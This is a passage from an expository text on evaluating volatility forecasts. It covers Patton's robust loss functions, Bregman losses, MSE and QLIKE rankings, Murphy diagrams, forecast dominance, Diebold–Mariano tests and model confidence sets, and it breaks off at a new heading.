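Hansen and Lunde's condition, that the curvature of the loss in the proxy must not depend on the forecast, is enough to protect a ranking from noise. Patton went further and described every loss that has this protection. In Patton's definition, a loss L is robust if, for any two forecasts h₁ and h₂ and any conditionally unbiased proxy x,

E[L(σ², h₁)] < E[L(σ², h₂)] exactly when E[L(x, h₁)] < E[L(x, h₂)]

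and the two forecasts tie on one side exactly when they tie on the other. Both forecasts may be poor. The definition concerns expected losses, so a finite sample can still produce the wrong ranking by chance.

### Why averaging removes the noise

Take a single day and subtract one forecast's loss from the other's. Under MSE, the squared proxy cancels:

(x − h₁)² − (x − h₂)² = h₁² − h₂² − 2(h₁ − h₂)x

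Under QLIKE, the logarithm of the proxy cancels, leaving

log(h₁/h₂) + (1/h₁ − 1/h₂)x

Each difference is a constant plus a multiple of x, where the constant and the multiplier depend only on the forecasts. Given the previous evening's information, x is therefore the only random quantity. Averaging over its possible values replaces x with its mean, σ², and gives exactly the difference the true variance would have given. This holds every day, however much σ² and the forecasts change, so it also holds for the average over many days.

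For example, suppose the true variance is 2 and the proxy is either 0.5 or 3.5 with equal probability. The table shows the loss of a correct forecast of 2 minus the loss of a forecast of 3, so a negative number means the correct forecast has the lower loss.

| Loss | Proxy is 0.5 | Proxy is 3.5 | Average | Using the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | −4 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| QLIKE | −0.322 | +0.178 | −0.072 | −0.072 |
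| Absolute error | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Squared log error | −1.289 | +0.289 | −0.500 | −0.164 |

When the proxy is 3.5, all four losses favour the wrong forecast. Under MSE and QLIKE, the average loss still ranks the forecasts correctly. Under absolute error, the correct forecast loses its whole advantage. Under squared log error, noise triples the advantage of the lower forecast, which happens to be the correct one here. This is because the difference in loss is linear in log x, not in the proxy x itself, and the mean of log x is below the log of the mean.

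### Patton's theorem

Proposition 1 of the 2011 article gives the general form. Under five assumptions, a loss is robust if and only if

L(x, h) = C̃(h) + B(x) + C(h)(x − h)

where C is a strictly decreasing function, C̃ is its antiderivative and B is a smooth function of the proxy alone. B adds the same amount to every forecast's loss, so it never affects a ranking. Apart from B, the proxy enters only through the last term, which is linear in x.

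For MSE, C(h) = −2h, C̃(h) = −h² and B(x) = x². For normalised QLIKE, C(h) = 1/h, C̃(h) = log h and B(x) = −log x, and the constant 1 cancels.

Patton assumes the following:

- The proxy is conditionally unbiased.
- Given what is known beforehand, the proxy may have any distribution on the nonnegative numbers that has a density.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in the forecast and the proxy, and its only minimum is where the two are equal.
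- Forecasts come from a closed, bounded set of positive numbers, with the true variance in its interior.
- The expected loss and its first two derivatives with respect to the forecast are finite.

In applied work the first assumption deserves the most attention, because with a biased proxy, averaging replaces x with the wrong number.

The argument given for MSE and QLIKE also proves one direction of this result, because under the stated form the difference between any two forecasts' losses is linear in x.

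For the other direction, suppose the loss is robust, and let h* be the forecast with the lowest expected loss against the proxy. By robustness, h* also has the lowest expected loss against the true variance, σ². The loss has its only minimum where forecast and outcome are equal, so h* equals σ², which is the mean of the proxy.

It remains to find every loss under which the mean is always the best forecast. Patton adapts an argument by Komunjer and Vuong for this. Gneiting describes a shorter route, due to Kent Osband, that uses outcomes with only two possible values. Suppose the outcome is a with probability p and b otherwise, with mean m. Write L′ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast. If m is the best forecast, the expected slope there is zero:

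p L′(a, m) + (1 − p) L′(b, m) = 0

The deviations from the mean also balance:

p(a − m) + (1 − p)(b − m) = 0

Moving the b terms to the right-hand side and dividing the first equation by the second gives

L′(a, m)/(a − m) = L′(b, m)/(b − m)

This holds for every a below m and every b above it, so the ratio can depend only on m. The slope of the loss at any forecast h is therefore some function c(h) times (x − h). Integrating over h gives Patton's formula, where C is the antiderivative of c. The loss has its minimum at h = x only if c is negative, so C must be decreasing.

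The proof shows that a loss function ranks every pair of forecasts correctly if and only if it gives the true variance the lowest expected loss for every distribution the proxy might have.

### The family that contains MSE and QLIKE

Patton's Proposition 2 identifies MSE as the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference x − h, and QLIKE as the only one that depends solely on the ratio x/h. Both results follow from the slope of a smooth robust loss with respect to h, which is always C′(h)(x − h). If the loss depends only on x − h, so does its slope, so C′(h) must be constant and the loss is MSE. If the loss depends only on x/h, so does its slope multiplied by h. That product is C′(h)h²(x/h − 1), so C′(h) must be a constant divided by h², and the loss is QLIKE.

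There are infinitely many other robust losses. The sum of MSE and QLIKE is one, because the sum of two decreasing functions is decreasing. But its rankings can depend on the units. Suppose the variances in the earlier example, 1 on the calm day and 100 on the turbulent day, are in squared percentage points. The combined loss then averages 14.7 for model A and 200.0 for model B, so A ranks first. Writing returns as decimals divides the MSE by 100 million and leaves QLIKE unchanged. The averages become 0.217 for A and 0.016 for B, so B ranks first.

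Homogeneous losses rank models the same way whatever the units, but other robust losses may not (Patton, Proposition 3). A loss is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying both the forecast and the outcome by a positive number a multiplies the loss by aᵏ. A change of units therefore multiplies every model's average loss by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Proposition 4 lists all the losses that are both robust and homogeneous, up to constants that don't affect rankings. A single shape parameter, b, indexes them. For any b other than −1 and −2, the loss is

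(xᵇ⁺² − hᵇ⁺²)/((b + 1)(b + 2)) − hᵇ⁺¹(x − h)/(b + 1)

Setting b = 0 gives ½(x − h)², half the MSE. The formula would divide by zero in two cases, which have their own expressions:

b = −1: h − x + x log(x/h)

b = −2: x/h − log(x/h) − 1

The case b = −2 is QLIKE. The slope of every member is hᵇ(h − x), so b determines how much the level of the forecast affects the penalty. The degree of homogeneity is b + 2. The next table shows the loss for forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 when the outcome is 1, and how the loss changes when forecast and outcome are both ten times larger.

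| b | Forecast of 0.5 | Forecast of 1.5 | Effect of multiplying both by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | × 1,000 |
| 0 (half the MSE) | 0.125 | 0.125 | × 100 |
| −1 | 0.193 | 0.095 | × 10 |
| −2 (QLIKE) | 0.307 | 0.072 | none |
| −5 | 1.417 | 0.034 | ÷ 1,000 |

When two forecasts miss by the same amount, one too low and the other too high, the low one has the larger loss if b is negative and the high one does if b is positive. At b = −5, the loss for the low forecast is about 42 times the loss for the high one, and the same percentage error produces a smaller loss when the variance is high than when it is low.

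The numbering of this family varies between papers. Gneiting indexes it by degree of homogeneity, so MSE is 2 and QLIKE is 0.

Laurent and colleagues connect the losses of degree two, one and zero with normal, Poisson and gamma distributions for the proxy. QLIKE corresponds to a gamma distribution for the proxy, even though it also follows from a normal distribution for the return.

### An older result about forecasting the mean

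Statisticians had already found this class of losses while studying a different question. They call a loss consistent for the mean if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the mean, whatever the distribution of the outcome. Leonard Savage characterised these losses in 1971. As Gneiting states the result, under mild smoothness conditions a loss that is zero for a perfect forecast is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

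φ(x) − φ(h) − φ′(h)(x − h)

for some convex function φ. Losses of this form are Bregman losses. Setting φ = −C̃ gives Patton's formula, with B chosen so that a perfect forecast has zero loss. For MSE, φ(x) is x², and for QLIKE it is −log x.

Geometrically, the loss is the vertical gap at the outcome x between the curve φ and its tangent at the forecast h. The loss is never negative because a convex curve never falls below its tangent. Changing the forecast changes the tangent but not the curve, so the difference between two forecasts' losses is the gap between two straight lines, which is linear in x.

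The shape of the curve also explains why MSE and QLIKE weight calm and turbulent days so differently. MSE's curve, x², bends equally everywhere, while QLIKE's, −log x, bends sharply near zero and very little further out.

Consistency and robustness lead to the same losses because a conditionally unbiased proxy is a random outcome with conditional mean σ². If a loss makes the mean the best forecast for every distribution, noise that leaves the mean unchanged cannot change which forecast is best.

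*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) also credits Reichelstein and Osband, Saerens, and Banerjee and colleagues with versions of Savage's result. Savage also proved the MSE half of Patton's Proposition 2, that squared error is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome.

### Exact robustness

Patton's definition concerns only the order of the forecasts. In principle, a loss could preserve that order while shrinking a large difference between their expected losses to almost nothing, so an analyst would need much more data to detect it. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, therefore define a stricter property, exact robustness. The expected difference between two forecasts' losses, given what was known beforehand, must be the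 same with the proxy as with the true outcome.

They prove that every loss that preserves the order also has this stricter property of preserving the size of the difference. These are again the Bregman losses. For MSE and QLIKE, the stricter property follows directly from the linear formulas.

Their theorem also needs fewer assumptions than Patton's. It does not require the loss to be differentiable, the proxy to have a density, or the forecast to be of the mean. Even so, they find that the mean is the only quantity whose forecasts can be compared robustly using any conditionally unbiased proxy. For medians and other quantiles, they show that robust comparison requires the proxy and the true outcome to have the same distribution.

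Absolute error can therefore misrank forecasts against a noisy proxy even when the outcome and the noise are symmetric, so that the mean and median coincide. In one simulation, forecaster A adds random noise to the best possible forecast, while forecaster B is always 0.8 below it. When A's noise has a variance of about 0.70, the two have the same expected absolute error against the true outcome. Against a proxy whose measurement error has half the variance of the outcome, A's expected absolute error is 0.005 higher than B's. If the variance of A's noise were 0.69, A would be better by 0.003 against the true outcome but worse by 0.002 against the proxy. The best possible forecast would still rank first against both the outcome and the proxy.

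Hoga and Dimitriadis apply the theory to US GDP growth, which statistical agencies also measure with error. They use six measures of growth to compare the squared errors of Federal Reserve staff forecasts made one and two quarters ahead. The one-quarter forecasts have the lower average loss under all six measures, by between 0.55 and 0.67. The advantage of two-quarter over four-quarter forecasts varies more, from 0.18 to 0.41. Exact robustness makes the expected loss differences equal across measures, but averages over a limited number of quarters can differ noticeably from their expected values.

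### Covariance matrices

A portfolio manager needs forecasts of covariances as well as variances. Laurent and colleagues extended Patton's theorem to this case, where the forecast H and the proxy X are matrices. Their general formula has the same structure as Patton's, but the function C̃ takes a matrix and its gradient replaces C. The proxy still enters linearly, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. In the published abstract, they describe the class as "of the Bregman type". They use "consistent" for the losses Patton calls "robust".

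With a single asset, MSE is the only robust loss that depends only on the forecast error. With several assets there are many, because an analyst can weight the errors differently. For two assets, the forecast has three errors, one for each variance and one for the covariance. Any quadratic function of these errors that is positive whenever at least one of them is nonzero is a robust loss. A common choice, the squared Frobenius distance, sums the squared errors of all the entries in the covariance matrix. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so its squared error counts twice.

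Taking the square root of this distance in each period destroys robustness. With only one asset, for example, it turns squared error into absolute error. Taking the root once, after averaging, doesn't change the order of the models.

The matrix counterpart of QLIKE is the Stein loss:

Tr(H⁻¹X) − log det(H⁻¹X) − N

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, det is the determinant and N is the number of assets. For N = 1 it reduces to normalised QLIKE. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026) uses the equivalent form log det(H) + Tr(H⁻¹X) to evaluate weekly forecasts. This form is also more practical when there are more assets than intraday returns. The realised covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero, which makes the Stein loss infinite, but the other form remains finite.

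Laurent and colleagues compared robust and non-robust losses in 500 simulated samples, each with 500 forecasts from ten models. One model had the same form as the process that generated the data. Under three robust losses, this model had the lowest average loss in 50–54% of samples when they evaluated forecasts against the true covariance matrix, and its relative performance stayed stable as the proxy became less accurate. Under three non-robust losses, it had the lowest average loss in about 50%, 36% and 26% of samples with an accurate proxy, and in 38%, 22% and 12% with a proxy based on 12-hour returns.

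Even with the true covariance matrix and a robust loss, the correct model failed to rank first in almost half the samples. Several competing models were close to it, and 500 forecasts were often too few to separate them.

### What noise can still change

Even under a robust loss, noise usually raises every forecast's expected loss by the same amount, which shrinks percentage improvements. In the earlier example, the true variance is 2 and the forecasts are 2 and 3. The correct forecast's loss is 100% lower when both are evaluated against the true variance. If they are evaluated against the squared return and returns are normal, its MSE is only 11% lower (8 against 9) and its normalised QLIKE only about 5% lower (1.270 against 1.342). Percentage improvements from studies that use different proxies are therefore not comparable.

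(The log h + x/h form of QLIKE is an exception. It is linear in x, so an unbiased proxy leaves even its expected level unchanged.)

Noise also makes the daily differences in loss more variable. In the same example, the difference in squared error has a mean of 1 in favour of the correct forecast. Its standard deviation is 5.7 when the proxy is the squared return and 0.64 when the proxy is realised variance from 78 five-minute returns. If the days are independent, reducing the standard error of the average to 0.5 takes 128 days with the squared return and two days with realised variance. A robust loss makes a poor proxy safe to use in a large enough sample, but a better proxy requires far fewer days.

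Robustness in Patton's sense doesn't protect a comparison from outliers either. Suppose the proxy is 100 on one day because of an extreme price move that neither model predicted. Under MSE, the forecast of 3 beats the correct forecast by 195 that day, which cancels the correct forecast's expected advantage over 195 ordinary days. Under QLIKE, it wins by 16.3, which cancels about 225 ordinary days. Pollok describes QLIKE as robust to extreme observations in the right tail. This is fair for turbulent days that both models predicted, because the multiplier on the proxy, 1/h₁ − 1/h₂, is usually small when both forecasts are high. It doesn't apply to a sudden spike when both forecasts are low.

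Two robust losses can still rank the same forecasts differently, as the IBM comparison showed. Laurent and colleagues distinguish a ranking that stays the same with a noisier proxy from one that stays the same under a different loss. Their theorem, like Patton's, guarantees only the former. The true variance ranks first under every robust loss, but the order of imperfect forecasts can depend on which loss is used.

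In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician has the lowest expected loss under both MSE and QLIKE, but the two losses rank the pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, and the optimist, who always forecasts 5, in opposite orders. The pessimist's average squared error is 7.61 and the optimist's is 22.73. Under QLIKE in the log h + x/h form, the pessimist's expected loss is 17.0 and the optimist's is 1.8.

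## Why two robust losses can still rank forecasts differently

All robust losses rank the true variance first, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently because they don't weight errors the same way at each level of variance.

### A loss as a weighted sum

The slope of a smooth robust loss at a forecast h is always w(h)(h − x), where x is the outcome and w is a positive function. The loss is zero at h = x, so adding up the slopes between the outcome and the forecast gives the loss itself:

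L(x, h) = ∫ₕˣ (x − θ) w(θ) dθ

Here θ runs over every variance level between the forecast and the outcome. Each level adds to the loss its distance from the outcome, multiplied by the weight w(θ).

For MSE the weight is constant. Setting w = 2 gives (x − h)². For QLIKE the weight is 1/θ²:

∫ₕˣ (x/θ² − 1/θ) dθ = x/h − 1 − log(x/h)

For the other members of Patton's family, the weight w is θᵇ. In the Bregman form, w is the second derivative of the convex function φ, so it measures how sharply φ bends at each level.

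The choice of weight can reverse the ranking of Gneiting's pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, and optimist, who always forecasts 5. Suppose the true variance is 1. The pessimist's loss adds up contributions from levels between 0.05 and 1, and the optimist's from levels between 1 and 5. MSE weights all levels equally, so the optimist's longer miss produces the larger loss, 16 against the pessimist's 0.90. QLIKE's weight is 400 at a level of 0.05 and only 0.04 at a level of 5, so the pessimist has the larger loss, 16.0 against the optimist's 0.81.

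The weight doesn't affect the ranking when both forecasts are on the same side of the true variance, because the sum for the more distant forecast then includes every level in the sum for the nearer one, plus others. Ehm et al. (2015) use this property in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* to show that a model has the lower expected loss under every loss that is consistent for the mean if its forecast lies between the other model's forecast and the true mean every day.

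Two robust losses can therefore rank two models differently only if the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the true variance on some days, or if each model is closer to it on different days. The earlier forecasts of 0.6 and 1.5, when the true variance was 1, illustrate the first case, and the example with one calm and one turbulent day illustrates the second.

### Murphy diagrams

The simplest weighting puts all the weight on a single level θ. Ehm and colleagues call the resulting loss an elementary score. It equals |x − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, and zero otherwise. Every consistent loss for the mean is a weighted sum of elementary scores.

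An elementary score can also be interpreted as a monetary loss. Suppose an investor can pay θ for something that will turn out to be worth x, and buys only if the forecast is above θ. If θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, the investor either overpays or misses a profit. Compared with perfect foresight, the investor loses |x − θ|.

A variance swap is such a trade for variances. The buyer pays a price fixed in advance and receives the realised variance. MSE is proportional to the average cost to a trader who is equally likely to face any price, while QLIKE corresponds to a trader who faces prices near 1 a hundred times as often as prices near 10.

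A Murphy diagram plots each model's average elementary score against θ. The area under a model's curve is half its MSE. Multiplying the curve's height at each θ by 1/θ² makes the area equal to the model's normalised QLIKE.

If model A's curve is never above model B's, A dominates B, meaning that it does at least as well under every robust loss. If the curves cross, some robust losses rank A higher and others rank B higher. MSE and QLIKE may still agree, since they are only two of the possible weightings.

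Murphy diagrams also work with a noisy proxy. On a given day, two forecasts have different elementary scores only when θ lies between them, and the difference is then x − θ or θ − x. Both are linear in x, so using a conditionally unbiased proxy raises the curves but doesn't change the expected gap between them.

Checking for dominance in a sample takes little computation. The gap between the curves is linear in θ except where θ equals one of the forecasts, where it can jump. Comparing the curves at each forecast and just below it is therefore enough, which for two models and 2,500 days means at most 10,000 comparisons.

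Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of the US economy. Over 186 quarters of recession probabilities, a survey of professional forecasters had a lower average score than a statistical model based on interest rates at every threshold. Over 129 quarters of inflation forecasts, the professional survey did better than a household survey at low thresholds but worse at high ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest this may be because households better matched the high inflation before 1992. Chance could also explain the change in ranking, since the 95% confidence bands for the difference in average score included zero at every threshold.

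Among ten forecasters in an artificial data set designed to resemble a public forecasting contest, one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs.

The confidence bands apply to one threshold at a time. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, develop tests that cover a range of thresholds or shape parameters. A forecast that dominates on average can also do worse in some periods. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) considers a stricter version, in which one forecast must be expected to do at least as well as the other at each time step.

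### Two faultless forecasters in opposite orders

MSE and QLIKE can disagree even when the proxy has no noise and neither forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose each day's variance is 1, 3, 20 or 30 with equal probability, and everyone can observe it afterwards. Both forecasters know in advance whether a day is in the low regime (1 or 3) or the high regime (20 or 30). Forecaster A also knows the exact value in the high regime, and forecaster B knows it in the low regime. When they don't know the exact value, they forecast the regime's mean.

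| True variance | Forecast A | Forecast B | Squared error A | Squared error B | QLIKE A | QLIKE B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.072 | 0.010 |

A beats B by a factor of 25 under MSE, and B beats A by a factor of about seven under QLIKE. These are expected values, so more data would not make the two rankings agree. Neither forecaster could do better under either loss without new information.

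In a Murphy diagram, A's curve is a triangle between 1 and 3 with a height of 0.25, and B's is a triangle between 20 and 30 with a height of 1.25. Each curve is zero where the other is positive. B's triangle has 25 times the area of A's, so A ranks better under MSE. QLIKE divides the height at each θ by θ², so A's peak becomes 0.0625 and B's becomes 0.002.

Other members of Patton's family rank one forecaster or the other first, depending on b. At b = −1, halfway between the two losses, A still has the lower expected loss, 0.13 against 0.25. The ranking switches at about b = −1.25.

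### When all robust losses agree

A third forecaster, C, knows only the regime and forecasts 2 or 25. C's MSE is 13.0 and its QLIKE is 0.082, both worse than A's and B's. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that when one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both use their information perfectly, the better-informed one has the lower expected loss under every strictly consistent loss function, unless the extra information never changes the forecast.

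This is because the better-informed forecaster could always have issued the other's forecast, and the conditional mean has a lower expected loss than any other forecast based on the same information. This result doesn't apply to A and B because each knows something the other doesn't.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out three conditions that together guarantee agreement:

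- One forecaster's information includes the other's.
- Both models are correctly specified, meaning that with the right parameters they give the true conditional mean for the information they use.
- Neither model has estimation error in its parameters.

Under these conditions, every Bregman loss gives the same ranking as MSE, so reporting QLIKE as well adds nothing in a large enough sample. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. Patton gives MSE and QLIKE in volatility forecasting as an example, and argues that in many realistic settings such sensitivity is "the norm, not the exception".

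Patton violates the conditions one at a time to show that each matters. The examples use a family of Bregman losses with weight e^(aθ), which allows negative outcomes. Setting a = 0 gives MSE, a negative a puts more weight on low values, and a positive a puts more on high values.

To illustrate misspecification, Patton simulates a series in which each value depends on the previous five. One model uses the latest value as its forecast, and the other uses the average of the latest two. Both models are misspecified, but neither has parameters to estimate. The first has the lower expected loss when a is near zero, and the second does when a is further from zero.

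The estimation-error example compares a correctly specified model with five lags to a model with only two, both estimated on the latest 36 observations. The five-lag model wins when a is near zero, but the two-lag model wins once a is more than about 0.4 from zero in either direction. Estimation error can also make a correctly specified model lose under MSE. In another simulation, of a highly persistent series, repeating the last value had a lower average squared error than a correctly specified five-lag model estimated on 100 observations. The five-lag model won under homogeneous losses of degree above about 3.5.

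The example with different information resembles the four-state one. One forecaster sees a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1, each with probability one half. The other sees a crisis signal, which lowers the outcome by 5 and arrives 5% of the time. The crisis forecaster does slightly better under MSE, with a loss of 2.00 against 2.19, and also wins when a is negative, because the crises produce the lowest outcomes. The other forecaster wins when high values get enough weight.

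Patton's conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) characterises dominance without requiring one forecaster's information to include the other's. One of its results covers auto-calibrated forecasts, for which the average outcome on days with a given forecast equals that forecast. Forecasters A and B both meet this condition. For instance, when A forecasts 2, the variance is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so it averages 2.

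With an auto-calibrated forecast, the last term of the Bregman formula, φ′(h)(x − h), averages to zero. The expected loss is then

E[φ(x)] − E[φ(h)]

The first term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast with the higher average φ(h) has the lower average loss. One forecast therefore dominates another exactly when its average φ(h) is at least as high for every convex φ. The dominant forecast is then said to be larger in convex order, which roughly means that it is more spread out. For an auto-calibrated forecast, more spread is a sign of more information.

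In the four-state example, neither set of forecasts is larger in this sense. For MSE, φ(h) is h², and both forecasters have the same average forecast, 13.5, so the one whose forecasts have the higher variance wins. That is A, whose forecasts vary more in absolute terms, with a variance of 144.75 against 132.75 for B. For QLIKE, φ(h) is −log h, so the forecaster with the lower average log forecast wins. That is B, whose forecasts vary more in proportional terms, with an average log forecast of 1.884 against 1.946 for A.

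Every loss can still rank two forecasters the same way when neither knows what the other knows. Suppose the outcome is the sum of four independent shocks with the same distribution and mean zero. A forecaster who knows two of the shocks dominates one who knows only one of the other two.

Krüger and Ziegel also give a condition under which robust losses agree on the ranking of two imperfect models. Suppose both models use the same information, and their forecasts equal the true conditional mean plus random errors that are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the unpredictable part of the outcome. Then the model with the smaller errors does at least as well under every robust loss, where "smaller" means that errors above any given size are no more likely. Two versions of a model that differ only in how precisely they estimate its parameters could meet this condition, but a model that is systematically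 too high in calm periods doesn't.

They test dominance on 3,580 daily forecasts of the log of a realised measure of the Dow Jones index's variance. One model uses the VIX and the other uses past absolute returns. Both appear auto-calibrated. Regressing the outcome on the forecast gives an R² of 64% for the VIX model and 48% for the other. The test does not reject dominance by the VIX model (p = 1) but rejects dominance by the other (p < 0.01). These results apply to Bregman losses for the log of variance. They do not establish the ranking by MSE or QLIKE on the variance scale, because converting the forecasts back to variances changes both the target and the weighting.

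### What the IBM comparison can show

For each loss and proxy in the IBM comparison, Patton computed a t-statistic, the average difference in loss divided by its standard error. Negative values favour the rolling window and positive values favour RiskMetrics. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

| Loss | t-statistics across the four proxies | Lower average loss |
|---|---|---|
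| MSE | −0.80 to −0.03 | Rolling window |
| QLIKE | 1.94 to 2.73 | RiskMetrics |

The t-statistics for MSE are all so close to zero that RiskMetrics could easily have the lower expected MSE as well. They have the same sign with all four proxies, but this adds little evidence because all four comparisons use the same forecasts and days.

If the expected rankings do differ, the likely reason is misspecification, since the true variance is unlikely to follow either model's formula exactly. Both formulas are fixed, so there is no estimation error. The information sets are also nested, because RiskMetrics uses the whole history of returns, including the 60 days in the window.

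The two formulas make different errors. The rolling window gives a turbulent day full weight for 60 days and then drops it, while RiskMetrics halves the weight about every 11 days. After a burst of volatility, the window's forecasts can therefore stay too high for weeks, and QLIKE gives errors in calm periods much more weight than MSE does. RiskMetrics relies more heavily on recent returns, so when volatility is constant, its forecasts are about as noisy as a 32-day average. That noise adds the most to MSE when the variance is high. This explanation is plausible, but average losses can't confirm it. A Murphy diagram of the IBM forecasts would show the variance levels at which each model does better.

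### Are contradictory rankings a reason to abandon robust losses?

Some researchers discount MSE when it conflicts with QLIKE. *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (2025) attributes a contradictory MSE result for one model to extreme jumps and spikes in volatility, and takes this as further support for using QLIKE. The explanation fits the weighting view, since MSE gives large variances far more influence. Whether that influence is a flaw depends on the user. Forecaster A does forecast better in the high regime, so an investor who mainly cares about turbulent days would want A.

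Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common practice of using only robust losses, arguing that two such losses can produce "completely contradictory rankings". They propose two likelihood-based alternatives, one using a t-distribution for daily data and the other an F-distribution for high-frequency data. For high-frequency data, they also allow squared error after taking the log of realised variance, which makes its distribution closer to normal, and they suggest another transformation that adapts to how far the data are from normal.

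They acknowledge that their likelihood-based losses are not exactly robust to noise in the proxy. The losses are robust in the classical sense that outliers have limited influence. This is an advantage in a finite sample, where a single spike can offset the evidence from hundreds of ordinary days under both MSE and QLIKE.

They are right that robust losses can contradict each other, but the four-state example shows that noise need not be the cause. Hoga and Dimitriadis proved exact robustness, so if MSE and QLIKE rank forecasts differently by expected loss with an unbiased proxy, they would also do so with the true variance.

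Using a non-robust loss therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement, and it brings back the distortions that robust losses avoid. One example is a loss based on the density of a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, with the squared return as the proxy. If returns follow that distribution, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the true variance. If returns are normal, that forecast is about 15% too high, and if their tails are fatter than assumed, it is too low. An analyst would have to know the distribution of returns to judge whether the ranking could be trusted.

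A loss based on the F-distribution can't be robust either if the forecast sets the distribution's scale. Apart from a term that doesn't affect rankings, such a loss depends only on the ratio x/h, and QLIKE is the only robust loss of that kind.

The distortion may be small when the proxy is accurate, as Patton's calculations for five-minute returns showed. With such data, an analyst might reasonably accept a slight bias for less sensitivity to outliers, but would still have to choose how to weight errors. In the four-state example, the average squared log error is 0.161 for A and 0.021 for B, so this loss ranks B first, as QLIKE does, while MSE ranks A first.

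## Testing whether a difference in average loss is real

Two models with equal expected losses will almost never have equal average losses in a sample. A significance test checks whether the gap between the averages is larger than chance would normally produce. The result depends on the loss function and the proxy as well as the models, which is why the IBM forecasts could differ significantly under QLIKE but not under MSE.

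### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It reduces the two series of losses to one series of daily differences and checks whether the mean of that series is zero:

1. For each day, subtract model B's loss from model A's.
2. Average the differences over all T days.
3. Estimate the standard error of that average, allowing for correlation between nearby days.
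4. Divide the average by its standard error to get a t-statistic.

If the expected losses are equal, the t-statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, hence the ±1.96 threshold.

The third step is needed because loss differences persist. A rolling window that is still too high three weeks after a burst of volatility will probably be too high tomorrow as well. Days that resemble their neighbours carry less information than the same number of independent days. The test therefore replaces the ordinary variance of the differences with a long-run variance,

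γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. The standard error is the square root of this divided by T.

In practice the sum can include only a limited number of days. Patton and Sheppard use the Newey–West estimator, which gives distant days less weight, and stop after ten days for a sample of 1,000. Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, stop after one day.

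Suppose 1,000 daily differences in loss have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 2. If the days are independent, the t-statistic is 2.21. If adjacent days have a correlation of 0.2 and days further apart have none, the t-statistic is 1.87, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The test compares the forecasts themselves, regardless of how they were produced. Comparing the underlying models at their ideal parameter values is harder when one model contains the other, such as HAR and HAR with an extra predictor. If the extra predictor is useless, the two models give identical forecasts at those values, and the t-statistic may not be normally distributed. Michael McCracken derived its distribution for this case in 2007.

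Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White extended the test in 2006 to check whether the expected difference varies with something known beforehand. Patton and Sheppard suggest using this extension to test whether one forecast's advantage is greater when volatility is high. That would be useful with MSE and QLIKE, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to such periods.

A test can significantly favour the wrong forecast if the loss function is poorly chosen. Patton gives an example in a 2006 version of the 2011 article, using squared error on standard deviations, with the squared return as the proxy and returns from a typical GARCH process. One forecast is the true variance and the other is 0.64 times the true variance. When the t-statistic is calculated from its expected moments, it exceeds 1.96 in favour of the wrong forecast after 145 trading days.

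### Comparing many models at once

Running the test on many pairs of models produces false discoveries. If 330 models were equally good, comparing one of them with each of the other 329 at the 5% level would give about 16 significant results by chance.

A joint test can check whether any model beats a chosen benchmark. Hansen and Lunde used one to compare GARCH(1,1) with its rivals. When there is no natural benchmark, the usual tool is the model confidence set, from *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011), which keeps every model that is not significantly worse than the best.

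The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they have equal expected losses. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst model and tests the rest again. The procedure stops the first time the test doesn't reject, and the remaining models form the set.

One version of the test computes a t-statistic for each model's average loss relative to the average across all remaining models, and uses the largest. The model with that t-statistic is the one to remove. Matching the removal rule to the test matters because a joint test can reject equality without showing which model caused the rejection. The distribution of the largest t-statistic depends on how the models' losses are correlated, so Hansen and colleagues estimate it by bootstrap, recomputing the statistic on many resampled versions of the data.

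In large samples, a 90% model confidence set contains all the best models with probability of at least 90%, and the chance that it contains any given inferior model goes to zero as the sample grows. Repeated testing doesn't inflate the error rate, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject. With enough data, the procedure removes the inferior models first, so it can wrongly remove a best model only once the best models are the only ones left.

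Studies often report a p-value for each model, which is the highest p-value from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. Suppose the first three tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The model that the third test would remove then has a p-value of 0.04 rather than 0.02, because at the 3% level, for example, the procedure would stop at the second test and never reach the third.

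A large set means the data contain too little information to separate the models, not that the models are equally good. The test compares only the models on the original list, and its result depends on the loss, so the same forecasts can produce different sets under MSE and QLIKE.

### Extreme days and the MSE test

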